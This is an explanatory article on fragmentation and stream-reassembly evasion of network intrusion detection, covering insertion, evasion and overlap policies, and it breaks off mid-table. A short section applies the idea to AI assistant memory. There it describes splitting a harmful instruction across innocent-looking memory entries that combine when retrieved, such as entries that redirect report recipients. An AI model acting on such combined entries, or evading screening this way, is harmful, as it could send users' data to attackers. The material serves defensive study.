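# Fragmentation evasion and stream reassembly in network intrusion detection, and what they teach about screening assistant memory

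## How do messages cross a network in pieces, and what does a detection system see?

A network intrusion detection system (the monitor) checks copies of network traffic for signs of attack. Traffic travels in pieces because every link limits the size of the packets it carries. The receiving computer joins the pieces before any program reads the message. A monitor that checks each piece separately can miss an attack that appears only when the pieces are joined.

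Engineers have tried to solve this problem since the late 1990s, and developers of AI assistants may now face a version of it. Many assistants store short notes from one conversation and use them in a later one, so an attacker could try to split a harmful instruction across several notes that each look innocent. The network problem arises from how two protocols, IP and TCP, work.

### IP packets and fragments

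The Internet Protocol (IP) moves data between computers in packets. Each packet has a header, which contains the sender's and receiver's addresses and other control information, followed by the data. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) specified version 4 of the protocol, which much of the internet still uses. A version 4 packet can be up to 65,535 bytes long, including the header, but most links have a much lower limit. Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks, normally carries packets of up to 1,500 bytes.

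When a packet is too large for the next link, the router cuts its data into fragments and sends each one as a separate packet with its own copy of the addresses. If the sender has set a "don't fragment" flag in the header, the router discards the packet instead. In IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, only the sender may fragment a packet. Routers further along do not normally put the fragments back together. The end host, which is the computer at the destination address, does this reassembly and then reads the data.

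Three header fields make reassembly possible. The identification field holds a number that the sender chose for the original packet, and all of that packet's fragments carry it. The fragment offset gives the position of the fragment's data within the original in units of 8 bytes, so every fragment except the last must hold a multiple of 8 bytes. The more-fragments flag is 1 on every fragment but the last, where it is 0. In Postel's example, a packet with 452 bytes of data must cross a link that takes packets of up to 280 bytes. A 20-byte header leaves room for 260 bytes of data, so the first fragment holds 256 bytes, the largest multiple of 8 that fits, with offset 0 and the flag at 1. The second holds the remaining 196 bytes, with offset 32 (256 ÷ 8) and the flag at 0.

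Fragments can arrive in any order, since IP treats each packet as unrelated to every other. In the procedure Postel sketches, the end host groups fragments that have the same source address, destination address, protocol number and identification. When the first fragment of a group arrives, the host sets aside a buffer, a table for ticking off 8-byte blocks, and a timer. It copies each fragment's data into the buffer at the position given by the offset and ticks off the blocks. The fragment with the flag set to 0 gives the total length. When the data has no gaps up to that length, the host passes the whole packet to the next stage. If the timer, which Postel recommended setting initially to 15 seconds, runs out first, the host discards everything. Until then, it has to store the unfinished packet. The information a system must keep about unfinished packets and open connections is called state.

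### TCP streams and segments

IP neither confirms that packets arrive nor resends lost ones. Programs that need every byte, such as mail servers, often rely on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on top of IP. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the 2022 edition of the standard, describes the service as a reliable, ordered stream of bytes. The sending computer cuts this stream into segments and puts each segment in an IP packet. The cuts need not match the boundaries between the application's messages. A web request may occupy one segment or several, and a segment may hold the end of one request and the start of another.

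A pair of sockets, one at each end, defines a TCP connection. A socket is an address together with a port number, which distinguishes the services on one computer. The two ends open the connection with a three-message handshake, in which each side sends its starting sequence number and confirms the other's. From then on every byte has a sequence number, and a segment's header gives the number of its first data byte. Sequence numbers are 32 bits long and start again from 0 when they run out. Going through all of them takes 34 seconds at one gigabit per second.

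The receiver reports its progress with acknowledgements. An acknowledgement with the number X means that every byte before X has arrived. If no acknowledgement comes in time, the sender transmits the data again. Copies of the same segment are therefore common on a healthy network, and the receiver uses the sequence numbers to recognise them. Before accepting a segment, the receiver also checks that the checksum, a short value the sender computes from the contents, matches. The sequence numbers must also overlap the window, the range of bytes that the receiver will currently accept.

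The same data can be both segmented and fragmented, since a router may fragment an IP packet that contains a TCP segment. TCP software tries to avoid this, partly because some firewalls drop fragments. Each end can announce the largest segment it will accept, and the sender can probe the path for the largest packet that every link will carry. A monitor still has to handle both segments and fragments. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) treats segmentation and fragmentation as one mechanism, called chunking, because in both cases the receiver uses numbers to put the pieces in their places.

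### One request, split both ways

For example, the line `GET /hours HTTP/1.0` asks a web server for a page with opening hours. It has 19 characters and is followed by two 2-byte line endings, for a total of 23 bytes. The table shows one way to divide the request into TCP segments, on a connection whose first data byte is numbered 1001, and one way to divide it into IP fragments.

| Piece | Contents | Position |
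|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | `GET /ho` | bytes 1001 to 1007 |
| Segment 2 | `urs HTTP` | bytes 1008 to 1015 |
| Segment 3 | `/1.0` and the line endings | bytes 1016 to 1023 |
| Fragment 1 | TCP header, then `GET` and a space | offset 0, more to come |
| Fragment 2 | `/hours H` | offset 3, more to come |
| Fragment 3 | `TTP/1.0` and the line endings | offset 4, last |

Suppose the network loses segment 2. The end host receives segment 1 and acknowledges with the number 1008, the next byte it expects. Segment 3 then arrives, and the host keeps it but acknowledges with 1008 again because segment 2 is still missing. After a while the sender transmits segment 2 again. The host now has every byte through 1023, so it acknowledges with 1024 and passes the web server program a continuous line of text, with no sign of where the segments were divided.

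For the fragments, the whole request sits in one segment. IP carries the segment's 20-byte TCP header and 23 bytes of text as 43 bytes of ordinary data, cut after bytes 24 and 32. If fragment 3 arrives first, the end host can work out the full length, because an offset of 4 means 32 bytes come before it and it holds 11 bytes, for a total of 43. The other two fragments then fill bytes 0 to 31. Only fragment 1 contains the port numbers, which are in the TCP header, so someone looking at fragment 2 or 3 alone could not tell which service the data was for.

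A router would have no reason to split this packet, because it is 63 bytes long with its IP header and Postel requires every router to forward packets of 68 bytes whole. But the format allows fragments with as little as 8 bytes of data, so a sender can split the packet itself and choose where to do so. An end host that follows the reassembly procedure will join the fragments regardless of who made them.

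A message can be divided in a very large number of ways. Suricata's *Inspection of raw stream data*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source monitor, gives 2<sup>99</sup> ways for 100 bytes that arrive in order, since each of the 99 places between neighbouring bytes may or may not have a cut. Even the 23-byte request has 2<sup>22</sup>, or about 4.2 million. Pieces that arrive out of order or more than once add to the total. Nobody could list every split form of an attack and search for each one, so Suricata rejoins the stream before searching it.

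### The passive monitor

The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two common ways to supply a monitor with copies of traffic. A network tap connects directly to the cable and copies everything the cable carries. A spanning port is a port on a switch, the device that links the computers of a local network. It gives access to all the traffic passing through the switch, although a heavily loaded switch may leave some of it out. The guide is old, and NIST retired a draft revision by Scarfone and Mell (2012) in 2022, but monitors are still set up this way. The documentation for Zeek, another open-source monitor, describes it as a passive traffic analyzer, and Zeek's deployment advice is to pick the tap or spanning port with the widest view of the network.

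A passive monitor observes traffic without sitting in its path. It does not slow the network down, and the computers on the network usually cannot tell it is there. But it cannot reliably stop an attack, and if it breaks down, traffic continues unchecked, which engineers call failing open. An inline monitor sits in the traffic's path, as a firewall does, and can block traffic.

Detection systems commonly compare traffic with signatures, which are known patterns, often strings of bytes, that mark an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, reported that most systems of the time searched for a substring. In their example, a monitor raised an alarm when a web request contained "phf", the name of a web server program that attackers were known to exploit. Signatures today can be more specific. An example in Suricata's rule-writing guide raises an alert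 only if an outgoing web request uses the GET method and has "rule" in the page's address.

People who write Suricata signatures can also choose whether to search individual TCP packets or only the reassembled stream. For the request in the table, a search for `/hours` in each of the three segments would find nothing, because the first cut falls in the middle of the word, but a search of the stream would find it. After reassembly, Suricata inspects the stream in chunks, and by default it varies their size at random so that an attacker cannot predict where the boundaries will fall.

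According to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, most products combine signatures with other methods, such as looking for departures from normal activity or following a protocol to check that each step makes sense. These methods also need related traffic to be in one place. In the guide's example, a large network divides its traffic between two sensors. If each sensor receives one step of an attack, and each step is benign on its own, the attack may go unrecognised even though the sensors together captured all of it.

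Reassembly does not remove the deeper difficulty, which is that the monitor is not the computer that reads the message. What matters for security is what the end host does with a packet. As Ptacek and Newsham pointed out, the monitor has to predict this from the packets it captures, while running on a different machine and often at a different point in the network. They give several reasons why the prediction can fail:

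- Most operating systems discard a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones might accept it.
- An end host that has run out of memory discards packets with nothing wrong with them.
- The monitor and the end host receive the same packet at slightly different times, and something may happen in the interval that changes how the end host treats it.

Knowing which operating system the end host runs helps with the first of these but does little for the other two. Twenty-seven years later, Aubard and colleagues traced the problem to the same two facts, that the monitor works from a copy and that it is a separate machine. If the monitor wrongly predicts how the end host will handle data, it may accept data the host rejects (insertion) or reject data the host accepts (evasion, in the narrow sense). The monitor and the host may also interpret the data differently when pieces cover the same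 bytes with different contents.

### The life of a memory entry

AI assistants built on language models increasingly have a long-term memory, and text passes through it in stages. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes such a memory as a store, a function that writes to it and a function that retrieves from it. A memory entry is one item of text in the store.

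Writing to memory begins with a candidate entry. Dash and colleagues distinguish four occasions for creating one: an explicit instruction to remember something, a standing policy to save useful information, summarising a long conversation, and converting a finished task into a reusable procedure. A developer can check the candidate before the assistant stores it (write-time screening), but Dash and colleagues found that systems typically have no such check. Current systems also lack a robust record of where an entry came from (its provenance).

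In a later conversation the assistant retrieves entries, which can also be checked before the model uses them (read-time screening). Of the two assistants in the study, OpenClaw searches its memory when the model calls a search tool, while HERMES loads its memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of each session. In both cases the entries become part of the text the model reads, and the model treats them as trusted knowledge.

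In both a network and an assistant's memory, a check may examine one piece while the effect comes from several. Write-time screening may look at a single entry, but the model may later read that entry alongside others that the assistant retrieved for the same query (co-retrieval). For example, one entry might record that weekly reports go to the project list, and another that the list now includes a new address. Together they determine who receives the reports, though neither entry sends anything by itself.

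## Why does inspecting each packet alone miss an attack?

A monitor that searches packets one at a time misses any signature split between packets, as with `/hours` in the earlier example. Searching for the parts would not help, because short strings are common in ordinary traffic. If the signature were `phf`, a search for `ph` would raise an alarm at every request for a page of photos.

In the *Subterfuge attacks* part of the paper that introduced the monitor now called Zeek, Paxson (1998) pointed out that a signature can also be split across packets by accident, though this is fairly rare. Suppose a long transfer fills segments of 1,460 bytes, which is what a 1,500-byte Ethernet packet can hold after two 20-byte headers. A 20-byte signature at a random place in the transfer crosses a boundary if it starts in any of the last 19 positions of a segment. The chance is 19 in 1,460, or about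 1.3%. A monitor that missed one attack in 77 might still be useful, but an attacker can choose where to split the signature. If every segment carries a single byte, a monitor that inspects each packet alone cannot match any signature longer than one byte.

### Packet filters and tiny fragments

Engineers first met a version of this problem in packet filters. A packet filter is a set of rules, usually in a router or firewall, that passes or drops packets according to their headers. Ziemba, Reed and Traina (1995), in *Security Considerations for IP Fragment Filtering*, explained that filters generally checked only the first fragment of a packet and let the others through, because the rules refer to fields in the TCP header, which is normally in the first fragment. If the filter drops that fragment, the end host cannot reassemble the packet, so the remaining fragments do no harm.

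The smallest possible first fragment holds only the first 8 bytes of the TCP header, which contain the port numbers and the sequence number. The flags, which distinguish a request to open a connection from later traffic, come after that. When a sender makes the first fragment this small, a rule against incoming connection requests has no flags to test, and the filter does not check the second fragment.

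Ziemba and colleagues proposed two remedies. The filter could drop the first fragment if it was too short to contain the fields that the rules need, or it could drop any TCP fragment with offset 1, which starts 8 bytes into the original data. The second remedy works because cutting a packet after its first 8 bytes always produces such a fragment. They recommended it as the general remedy because it also stopped a related trick in which a later fragment overlaps the header and changes it after the filter has approved it.

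Six years later, Miller (2001), in *Protection Against a Variant of the Tiny Fragment Attack*, showed that the recommended remedy could fail. The remedy relied on fragments coming from a real packet that had been cut up, but an attacker can forge fragments one by one and leave out the one with offset 1. Miller proposed applying both checks together.

A filter can also store its decision on a packet's first fragment and apply it to the rest, as in an earlier scheme by Mogul that Ziemba and colleagues described. The scheme fails if a later fragment arrives before the first one, or if some fragments take a route that bypasses the filter. Firewalls that keep no such state still have no good way to handle later fragments. According to *IP Fragmentation Considered Fragile* (Bonica, Baker and colleagues, 2020), they can accept all of them, which may admit some attacks, or block all of them, which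 may cut off legitimate traffic.

The fields a packet filter needs are near the start of the packet, but a signature can be anywhere in a stream. A minimum size for the first fragment would therefore not protect a monitor, which has to reassemble the data.

### Joining the pieces

Paxson ranked methods of searching traffic for a signature by how hard they are to defeat. The simplest improvement on searching single packets is to keep some of the earlier text, perhaps from the beginning of the current line, and search it together with the next packet. This works as long as every packet arrives in order. A lost or late packet leaves a gap, and the search misses a signature that runs into it.

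To handle gaps, the monitor can do full reassembly, ordering the data by sequence number as an end host does. It can then search from the start of the connection up to the first remaining gap.

Full reassembly can still go wrong, because an attacker can send packets that pass the monitor but never reach the end host. In Paxson's example, the attacker first sends the harmless text `USER nice` this way, then sends `USER root` with the same sequence numbers in packets that do reach the host. The second set of packets looks like an ordinary retransmission. If the monitor discards retransmitted data without checking it, its copy of the stream contains `nice` while the end host's contains `root`.

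Paxson's defence compared retransmitted data with the data it overlapped and raised an alarm if the two differed. A correctly working TCP program always resends the same bytes, so a difference means faulty software, damage that the checksum failed to catch, or an attack. The alarm does not show which version the end host used.

### Insertion and evasion

The terms "insertion" and "evasion" come from Ptacek and Newsham. The `USER nice` packets are an insertion because their text enters only the monitor's copy of the stream. In the narrow sense, evasion means that text enters only the receiving host's copy. Engineers also use "evasion" for any way of escaping detection, including insertion. The table gives Ptacek and Newsham's examples of insertion and narrow-sense evasion, both based on a web request that the monitor should recognise as an attack.

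| Mistake | Text the end host reads | Text the monitor searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | `GET /cgi-bin/phf?` | `GET /cgi-bin/phf?` |
| Insertion | `GET /cgi-bin/phf?` | `GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetecttthisforme?` |
| Evasion | `GET /cgi-bin/phf?` | `GET /gin/f` |

In the insertion attack, the attacker sends extra letters in packets that only the monitor accepts. The letters `p`, `h` and `f` still appear in order, but a search for `phf` fails because other letters separate them. In the evasion attack, the attacker puts parts of the request in packets that the monitor wrongly discards. The web server receives the same request in all three cases.

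Ptacek and Newsham said attackers can seldom add or remove single letters this freely. Disrupting reassembly is more practical. For example, a packet that only the monitor accepts may use up a range of sequence numbers, so that the monitor cannot place the genuine data that follows. It may also overwrite data the monitor already holds.

Insertion and evasion can have ordinary causes. A monitor that does not verify checksums, for example, is open to insertion. TCP also allows a sender to put data in the first packet of the handshake, so a monitor that starts recording only after the handshake is open to evasion because it will miss that data.

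Making the monitor stricter, so that it rejects anything an end host might reject, counters insertion but allows evasion, because the monitor will also reject some packets that an end host accepts, and these can carry an attack. Making it more lenient reduces evasion but allows insertion again. Suppose a monitor watches two computers, and computer A accepts a certain unusual packet while computer B rejects it. An attacker can use insertion against B if the monitor accepts all such packets, or evasion against A if it rejects them all. No single level of strictness works for both computers, so the monitor has to accept exactly what each one accepts and then join the pieces in the same way that computer does.

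Ptacek and Newsham found that conditions allowing insertion were the most common weakness in the products they tested, but they considered evasion easier to exploit and more damaging, because a whole session can pass in packets that the monitor ignores.

### Three sources of error

Some of these mistakes are programming faults, and others come from a lack of information. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) distinguishes three sources of error.

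One problem is incomplete analysis, where the monitor does not handle everything a protocol allows. A monitor has this fault if it cannot reassemble fragments, or can reassemble them only when they arrive in order. In principle, developers can fix this by writing a more complete program.

A monitor can also miss an attack because it does not know how the end host will handle the packets. Protocol standards do not settle every unusual case, so operating systems handle some of them differently. When two fragments overlap and disagree, for example, some systems keep the data that arrived first and others do not. A monitor that does not know which system the host runs cannot tell which data it will keep.

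The remaining source is the unknown network path between the monitor and the end host. Every IP packet carries a time-to-live number that each router reduces by one, and a router that reduces it to zero discards the packet. If the end host is four routers beyond the monitor and a packet passes the monitor with a time-to-live of 3, the packet will not arrive. The monitor can read the 3, but it can't tell whether the packet will arrive unless it also knows how many routers lie ahead. The same difficulty arises with a packet marked "don't fragment" that is too large for a link further along.

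Better programming alone can fix only incomplete analysis. The other two problems require facts that are not in the traffic, and without those facts the monitor faces what Ptacek and Newsham called ambiguity. Of the nine ambiguities they list, six depend on the end host's operating system, one on how its administrator has configured it, and two on the layout of the network. An attacker may be able to learn these facts by sending test traffic to the end host and observing the replies, but a passive monitor cannot, because it sends nothing.

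A monitor could raise an alarm whenever it sees strange traffic, such as overlapping pieces. Ptacek and Newsham thought this was better than nothing. Overlapping pieces are uncommon, and they considered a connection made up entirely of overlapping segments almost certainly an attack. Handley and colleagues were more doubtful, because the operator would learn that an attack may be in progress but not which one. The monitor would also raise many false alarms, since networks carry a noticeable amount of odd but harmless traffic, including overlapping fragments and retransmissions that disagree with the original. The two positions are compatible. A connection full of conflicts is strong evidence of an attack, but an attacker may need only one conflict in the right place, and a single conflict is weak evidence.

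Handley and colleagues concluded that attackers would eventually be able to evade passive monitoring completely unless developers dealt with all three sources of error. They assumed an attacker who knows how the monitor works and what its signatures are, and is trying to avoid it. This was reasonable in 2001, when security researchers had already released toolkits that tested monitors with such tricks.

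### The 1998 test

Ptacek and Newsham also tested whether four real products made these mistakes. RealSecure, NetRanger and SessionWall-3 were ready-made detection systems, while Network Flight Recorder (NFR) was a programmable monitoring engine that could serve as one. All four recognised the request `GET /cgi-bin/phf?` as an attack. Ptacek and Newsham sent this same text in every test and varied only the packets that carried it.

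The testers ran most of the tests on a small Ethernet network with no other traffic. One computer sent packets to a target computer while the monitor under test watched. The target, which served as the control, ran FreeBSD 2.2, a Unix-like operating system. In almost all the tests, a program on the target printed every character that its TCP software delivered, so the testers could see what the target had received and check whether the monitor had raised an alarm. When a monitor missed the attack, they restarted it and repeated the test several times, and they also sent the request in the ordinary way to confirm that the monitor still worked.

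NetRanger came only with its own hardware, so Ptacek and Newsham tested it over the internet at an organisation that already used it and could not run every test. The table shows part of the results.

| How the request was sent | Correct result | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one segment | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| In one-character segments, in order | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
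| In IP fragments (seven tests) | alarm | no alarm | no alarm (six tests) | no alarm | no alarm |
| With wrong IP checksums | no alarm | alarm | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| With wrong TCP checksums | no alarm | alarm | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Without the acknowledgement flag | no alarm | alarm | not tested | no alarm | alarm |
| In the first packet of the handshake | alarm | alarm | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |

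All four products caught the request when it arrived as 17 one-character segments in order. None of those segments contained `phf`, so every product could join TCP data in the simplest case, and it was fair to market them at the time as more than single-packet scanners.

All four products missed the attack in every IP fragmentation test they were given. NetRanger was given six tests and the others seven, making 27 failures in 27 combinations of product and test. Six of the seven tests contained no conflicting data. They included fragments in the correct order, one fragment out of place, one fragment sent twice, and the last fragment sent first. An end host that follows the reassembly procedure in the IP standard can handle all of these, and the target did.

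The four products did not all fail for the same reason. Handley and colleagues later wrote that none of them correctly reassembled fragments, but NFR could do so in at least one case. Ptacek and Newsham, who had access to its source code, confirmed in a separate test that it could reassemble a fragmented packet of UDP, a simpler protocol without streams. NFR still did not match signatures in TCP data that arrived in fragments, because the reassembled data did not reach the part of the program that searched for attacks.

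In the three tests with wrong checksums or a missing flag, a monitor should not raise an alarm, because an alarm means it accepted data that the target discarded. RealSecure and NFR failed all three tests. SessionWall-3 passed all three, but it missed the request in the first packet of the handshake, which RealSecure and NFR caught. Better programming could have corrected both kinds of mistake, since FreeBSD consistently rejects wrong checksums and consistently accepts data in the first packet, and a monitor could follow both rules. A monitor has to choose between being lenient and being strict only when it lacks the information to determine which rule applies.

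The results for duplicate and overlapping segments are less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. According to its text, RealSecure never detected the attack when several segments had the same sequence number, but the results table records an alarm from every product in the tests defined as using duplicate segments. For NetRanger's failure on duplicate segments, the text also names a test that is defined as sending segments out of order. A likely explanation is that the rows in that part of the table follow an older numbering of the tests. The contradiction appears in both the PDF and the web version, so individual TCP results from those rows are not reliable. The fragmentation results are not affected, because the table and the text agree on them.

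Ptacek and Newsham tested the products as black boxes, controlling the input and observing only whether an alarm followed. A missed attack is strong evidence against the tested version of a product, because the target received the attack and the monitor was working and had a signature for it. A detected attack is weaker evidence in the product's favor, because a product that catches a string in one arrangement may miss it in another. The tests usually could not locate a fault inside a product. The testers could separate reassembly from matching only in NFR, because they had its source code. They ran the tests on a quiet network, so the results don't cover performance under load.

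Four products are a small sample, though Ptacek and Newsham described them as among the most popular on the market. They warned against comparing the products by how many tests they failed, since one bug could cause many failures, as the lack of fragment handling did. The test did not measure how often real attackers used these methods. Ptacek and Newsham said only that they had no reason to think skilled attackers were not already using them.

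The paper's largest claim is that monitors need a fundamental redesign before anyone can fully trust them. This claim is based on the argument about missing information, which would hold even for a monitor without bugs. The test alone does not establish it, because Ptacek and Newsham judged many of the faults it found to be minor and easy to fix.

Later results fit this division. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, a magazine test, covered two newer products. Both detected every attack the reviewers sent, including fragmented and reordered ones, though they also raised some odd false alarms. Today Suricata, Zeek and Snort, another open-source monitor, all reassemble traffic. But Aubard and colleagues found in 2025 that each still joined some overlapping pieces differently from some end hosts.

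## How can the same pieces be read as different messages?

Two pieces of a message overlap when both contain data for the same position in it. The overlap is harmless unless the data differ. In that case, the receiving computer has to use one version, and not all computers use the same one.

Suppose a computer receives two fragments of one packet. The first starts at offset 0 and holds the 16 bytes `The shop is open`. The second starts at offset 1, which is 8 bytes into the packet's data, and holds a space followed by `is shut today`. Both fragments cover bytes 8 to 15, where the first has `is open` and the second has `is shut`. A computer that keeps the data it received first reads `The shop is open today`, while one that lets later data replace earlier data reads `The shop is shut today`.

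Both fragments can have valid headers, so the receiver cannot tell from the headers which version to keep. A checksum over the whole message may not help either. Aubard and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust the overlapping data to match the checksum.

Overlap also complicates the definitions of insertion and evasion. Ptacek and Newsham assumed that a computer accepts or rejects each piece as a whole, but a computer that reads `The shop is open today` has rejected one part of the second fragment and accepted the rest. Aubard and colleagues therefore define the two attacks by their results. An evasion leaves the malicious text only in the end host's reassembled data, and an insertion leaves it only in the monitor's.

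### What the standards leave open

The designers of IP expected only harmless overlaps. Postel suggested that a TCP program resending a segment could give the new packet the same identification number as the old one, so the receiver could complete the segment with fragments from either copy. If routers cut the two copies at different places, the fragments would overlap, but their data would match.

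When fragments "contain the same data", the reassembly procedure in Postel's standard uses the copy that arrived last. The standard does not specify what a computer should do when the data differ. It also offers the procedure only as an example, so operating system developers could write their own.

Clark (1982), in *IP datagram reassembly algorithms*, described an alternative way to reassemble packets. Clark's program keeps a list of holes, which are the parts of the packet that have not arrived. The list starts with one hole covering the whole packet. An arriving fragment may fill a hole, shorten it or split it in two, and the packet is complete when no holes remain. Clark wrote that this worked for any pattern of overlap and duplication. But the list only shows where data is missing, and the program never compares the contents of overlapping fragments.

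If all the fragments come from the same original data, a programmer can copy each arriving fragment into the buffer whole, or copy only the part that fills a hole, and the finished packet will be the same. If overlapping fragments conflict, copying them whole keeps the data that arrived last, while filling only the holes keeps the data that arrived first. Operating systems may have come to differ through choices like this one, which made no difference to ordinary traffic.

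The TCP standard partly specifies how a receiver handles overlapping data in a stream. According to Eddy, if a segment contains both new bytes and bytes the receiver has already processed, the receiver processes only the new ones. Later data therefore cannot change text that the receiver has already passed to a program.

Eddy's standard recommends holding segments that arrive beyond a gap and processing them later, but it gives no rule for choosing between two that conflict. In the earlier example of a web request, the network lost segment 2, and the end host kept segment 3 until segment 2 arrived. If another segment had arrived during the wait with the same sequence numbers as segment 3 but different text, the host would have had two versions of the same bytes. An attacker can create this situation by leaving a gap on purpose.

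### How IPv6 came to forbid overlap

IPv6 also allowed overlapping fragments at first. *Handling of Overlapping IPv6 Fragments* (Krishnan, 2009) banned them because they could defeat firewalls. In IPv4, dropping any TCP fragment with offset 1, as Ziemba and colleagues had recommended, works because the TCP header comes at the start of the packet's data. An IPv6 packet can have other headers before the TCP header, so a fragment that overwrites the TCP header may have a higher offset.

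In Krishnan's example, the first fragment looks like a reply to a connection that a computer inside the network opened, so the firewall lets the whole packet through. The second fragment then replaces the flags in the TCP header, and the end host treats the packet as a request for a new connection. Krishnan considered the attack more serious in IPv6 because the second fragment could also replace the port numbers.

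Under Krishnan's rule, a sender must not create overlapping fragments. A receiver that finds an overlap must discard the whole packet, including any fragments that have not arrived yet, without reporting an error. So the receiver no longer has to choose between two versions of the overlapping data.

In *RFC Errata*, Perreault (2012) reported the requirement to discard future fragments as a technical error, and the standards body accepted a correction that removed it. To obey the original wording, a computer would have to remember which packets it had abandoned. Michal (2020) explained on a developers' mailing list that this would be too complicated, would make the computer vulnerable to attacks that try to overload it (denial of service), and could cause it to drop legitimate new fragments.

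The current IPv6 standard, from 2017, keeps the rest of the rule. According to a note by FreeBSD developers on their own software, a receiver that finds an overlap must abandon reassembly and discard all the fragments it has received for that packet. The standard allows but does not require an exception for exact duplicates. If the network accidentally delivers one fragment twice, a computer that makes the exception can still complete the packet, while one that does not will discard it. A monitor therefore cannot be certain that the end host received the message, even though it can determine the message's contents.

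The ban also works only if operating systems follow it. Di Paolo, Bassetti and Spognardi tested Linux, Windows and BSD systems in *A New Model for Testing IPv6 Fragment Handling* (2023), and according to Aubard and colleagues, none fully complied.

The IPv4 standard still has no such ban, but some developers apply one anyway. Hemminger (2026), in *ip_frag*, proposed that a packet-processing library discard overlapping fragments in both IPv4 and IPv6. Hemminger noted that Linux already did this for IPv4 and argued that overlap had no legitimate use. Postel's suggestion of combining fragments from two copies was a legitimate use, but losing it matters little because a TCP sender can resend the whole segment.

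TCP could not adopt the same ban on overlaps. It routinely retransmits data, so a receiver that ended a connection at every overlap would often end healthy ones. The receiver could end only connections whose overlapping data conflicts, but it would have to keep the earlier data to compare the two versions.

### Six fragments, five messages

A computer's reassembly policy is its rule for choosing between overlapping pieces. Researchers can compare policies using a sequence of six fragments that Aubard and colleagues call the Shankar and Paxson model, after the researchers who used it in 2003. The table shows the positions each fragment covers, in units of 8 bytes. The fragments arrive in numerical order, and each contains only its own number, so the reassembled data shows which fragment supplied each unit.

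| Fragment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | | | | | |
| 2 | | | | | 2 | 2 | | | | | | |
| 3 | | | | | | | 3 | 3 | 3 | | | |
| 4 | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | | | | | | | |
| 5 | | | | | | | 5 | 5 | 5 | | | |
| 6 | | | | | | | | | | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Positions 0, 3, 5, 9, 10 and 11 each appear in only one fragment, so their contents are certain. Fragment 4 conflicts with fragment 1 at positions 1 and 2 and with fragment 2 at position 4, and fragment 5 conflicts with fragment 3 at positions 6 to 8. A policy has to settle these three conflicts, and five policies give five different results.

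| Policy | Rule | 1 or 4? | 2 or 4? | 3 or 5? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Keep the data that arrived first. | 1 | 2 | 3 | `111422333666` |
| Last | Keep the data that arrived last. | 4 | 4 | 5 | `144442555666` |
| BSD | Keep the fragment with the lower starting position; in a tie, keep the one that arrived first. | 1 | 4 | 3 | `111442333666` |
| BSD-right | Keep the fragment with the higher starting position; in a tie, keep the one that arrived last. | 4 | 2 | 5 | `144422555666` |
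| Linux | Keep the fragment with the lower starting position; in a tie, keep the one that arrived last. | 1 | 4 | 5 | `111442555666` |

For example, the BSD policy keeps fragment 1 over fragment 4 because fragment 1 starts at position 0 and fragment 4 starts at position 1. It keeps fragment 4 over fragment 2, which starts at position 4, even though fragment 2 arrived earlier. Fragments 3 and 5 both start at position 6, so it keeps fragment 3, which arrived first. The Linux policy differs only in this tie, where it keeps fragment 5.

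Suppose an attack fills all four units of fragment 4. Only a computer with the Last policy reads the whole attack. If the end host uses Last and the monitor uses First, the monitor finds `1142` at those positions and raises no alarm. If the policies are swapped, the monitor raises an alarm about an attack that the end host never reads.

Clark's list of holes would not reveal these conflicts. After the first three fragments, the remaining holes are position 3 and everything from position 9 onwards. Fragment 4 fills position 3, fragment 5 fills nothing, and fragment 6 fills the last hole. The program then treats the packet as complete, although fragments 4 and 5 contradicted earlier data at six positions.

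The order of arrival can also change the result, even when the rule stays the same. Postel's example procedure copies each whole fragment into the buffer, so it normally gives the same result as the Last policy. But it passes the packet on as soon as there are no gaps. If fragment 6 had arrived before all the others, the packet would have been complete after fragment 4, and fragment 5 would have come too late. The computer would have read `144442333666`, which is not among the five results in the table.

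The policy names refer to operating systems as they were about twenty years ago. BSD is a family of Unix-like systems that includes FreeBSD. In newer tests with several overlaps in one packet, Aubard and colleagues found that Linux and Windows ignored the overlapping IPv4 fragments. A current computer running either system would therefore probably not deliver this packet.

The rules in the table are also simplifications. When two pieces overlap, the one that arrives second can start before, at or after the start of the first, and end before, at or after the end of the first. That gives nine kinds of overlap, and the six fragments include only three of them. A complete policy must cover all nine, and even that may not be enough when three pieces overlap. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results for pairs were enough to work out the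 results for three pieces in only 25 of 61 protocol implementations.

In their earlier paper, Aubard and colleagues recommended that all operating systems adopt the same policy, such as always keeping the original data. The ambiguity would then disappear gradually as people installed new versions. Until then, a monitor has to deal with computers that read the same pieces differently.

### Can a monitor follow every reading?

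If a monitor does not know how the end host will read the traffic, it could follow every possible reading at once. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes this method, called bifurcating analysis. When the monitor reaches an ambiguity, it copies its record of the connection for each interpretation, then analyses each copy independently as more packets arrive.

Handley and colleagues give an example from Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to another computer by typing text. Some computers erase the last character when they receive BACKSPACE, and others when they receive DELETE. A monitor that does not know which one the end host uses may misread the name of a user who corrects a typing mistake. If someone types `roor`, then DELETE, then `t`, the name is `root` on a computer where DELETE erases the last character. On the other kind of computer, DELETE is an extra character in the name.

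The monitor can keep two records, one for each kind of computer. Users cannot change the meaning of the two characters until they have logged in, so one of the records stays correct throughout the login. Two records are enough even if the user makes a hundred corrections, because the effect of every correction depends on which kind of computer the end host is.

Conflicting TCP segments can create many more possible readings. In another example from Handley and colleagues, an attacker leaves a gap in the stream, then sends two versions of each of the next four letters.

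| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
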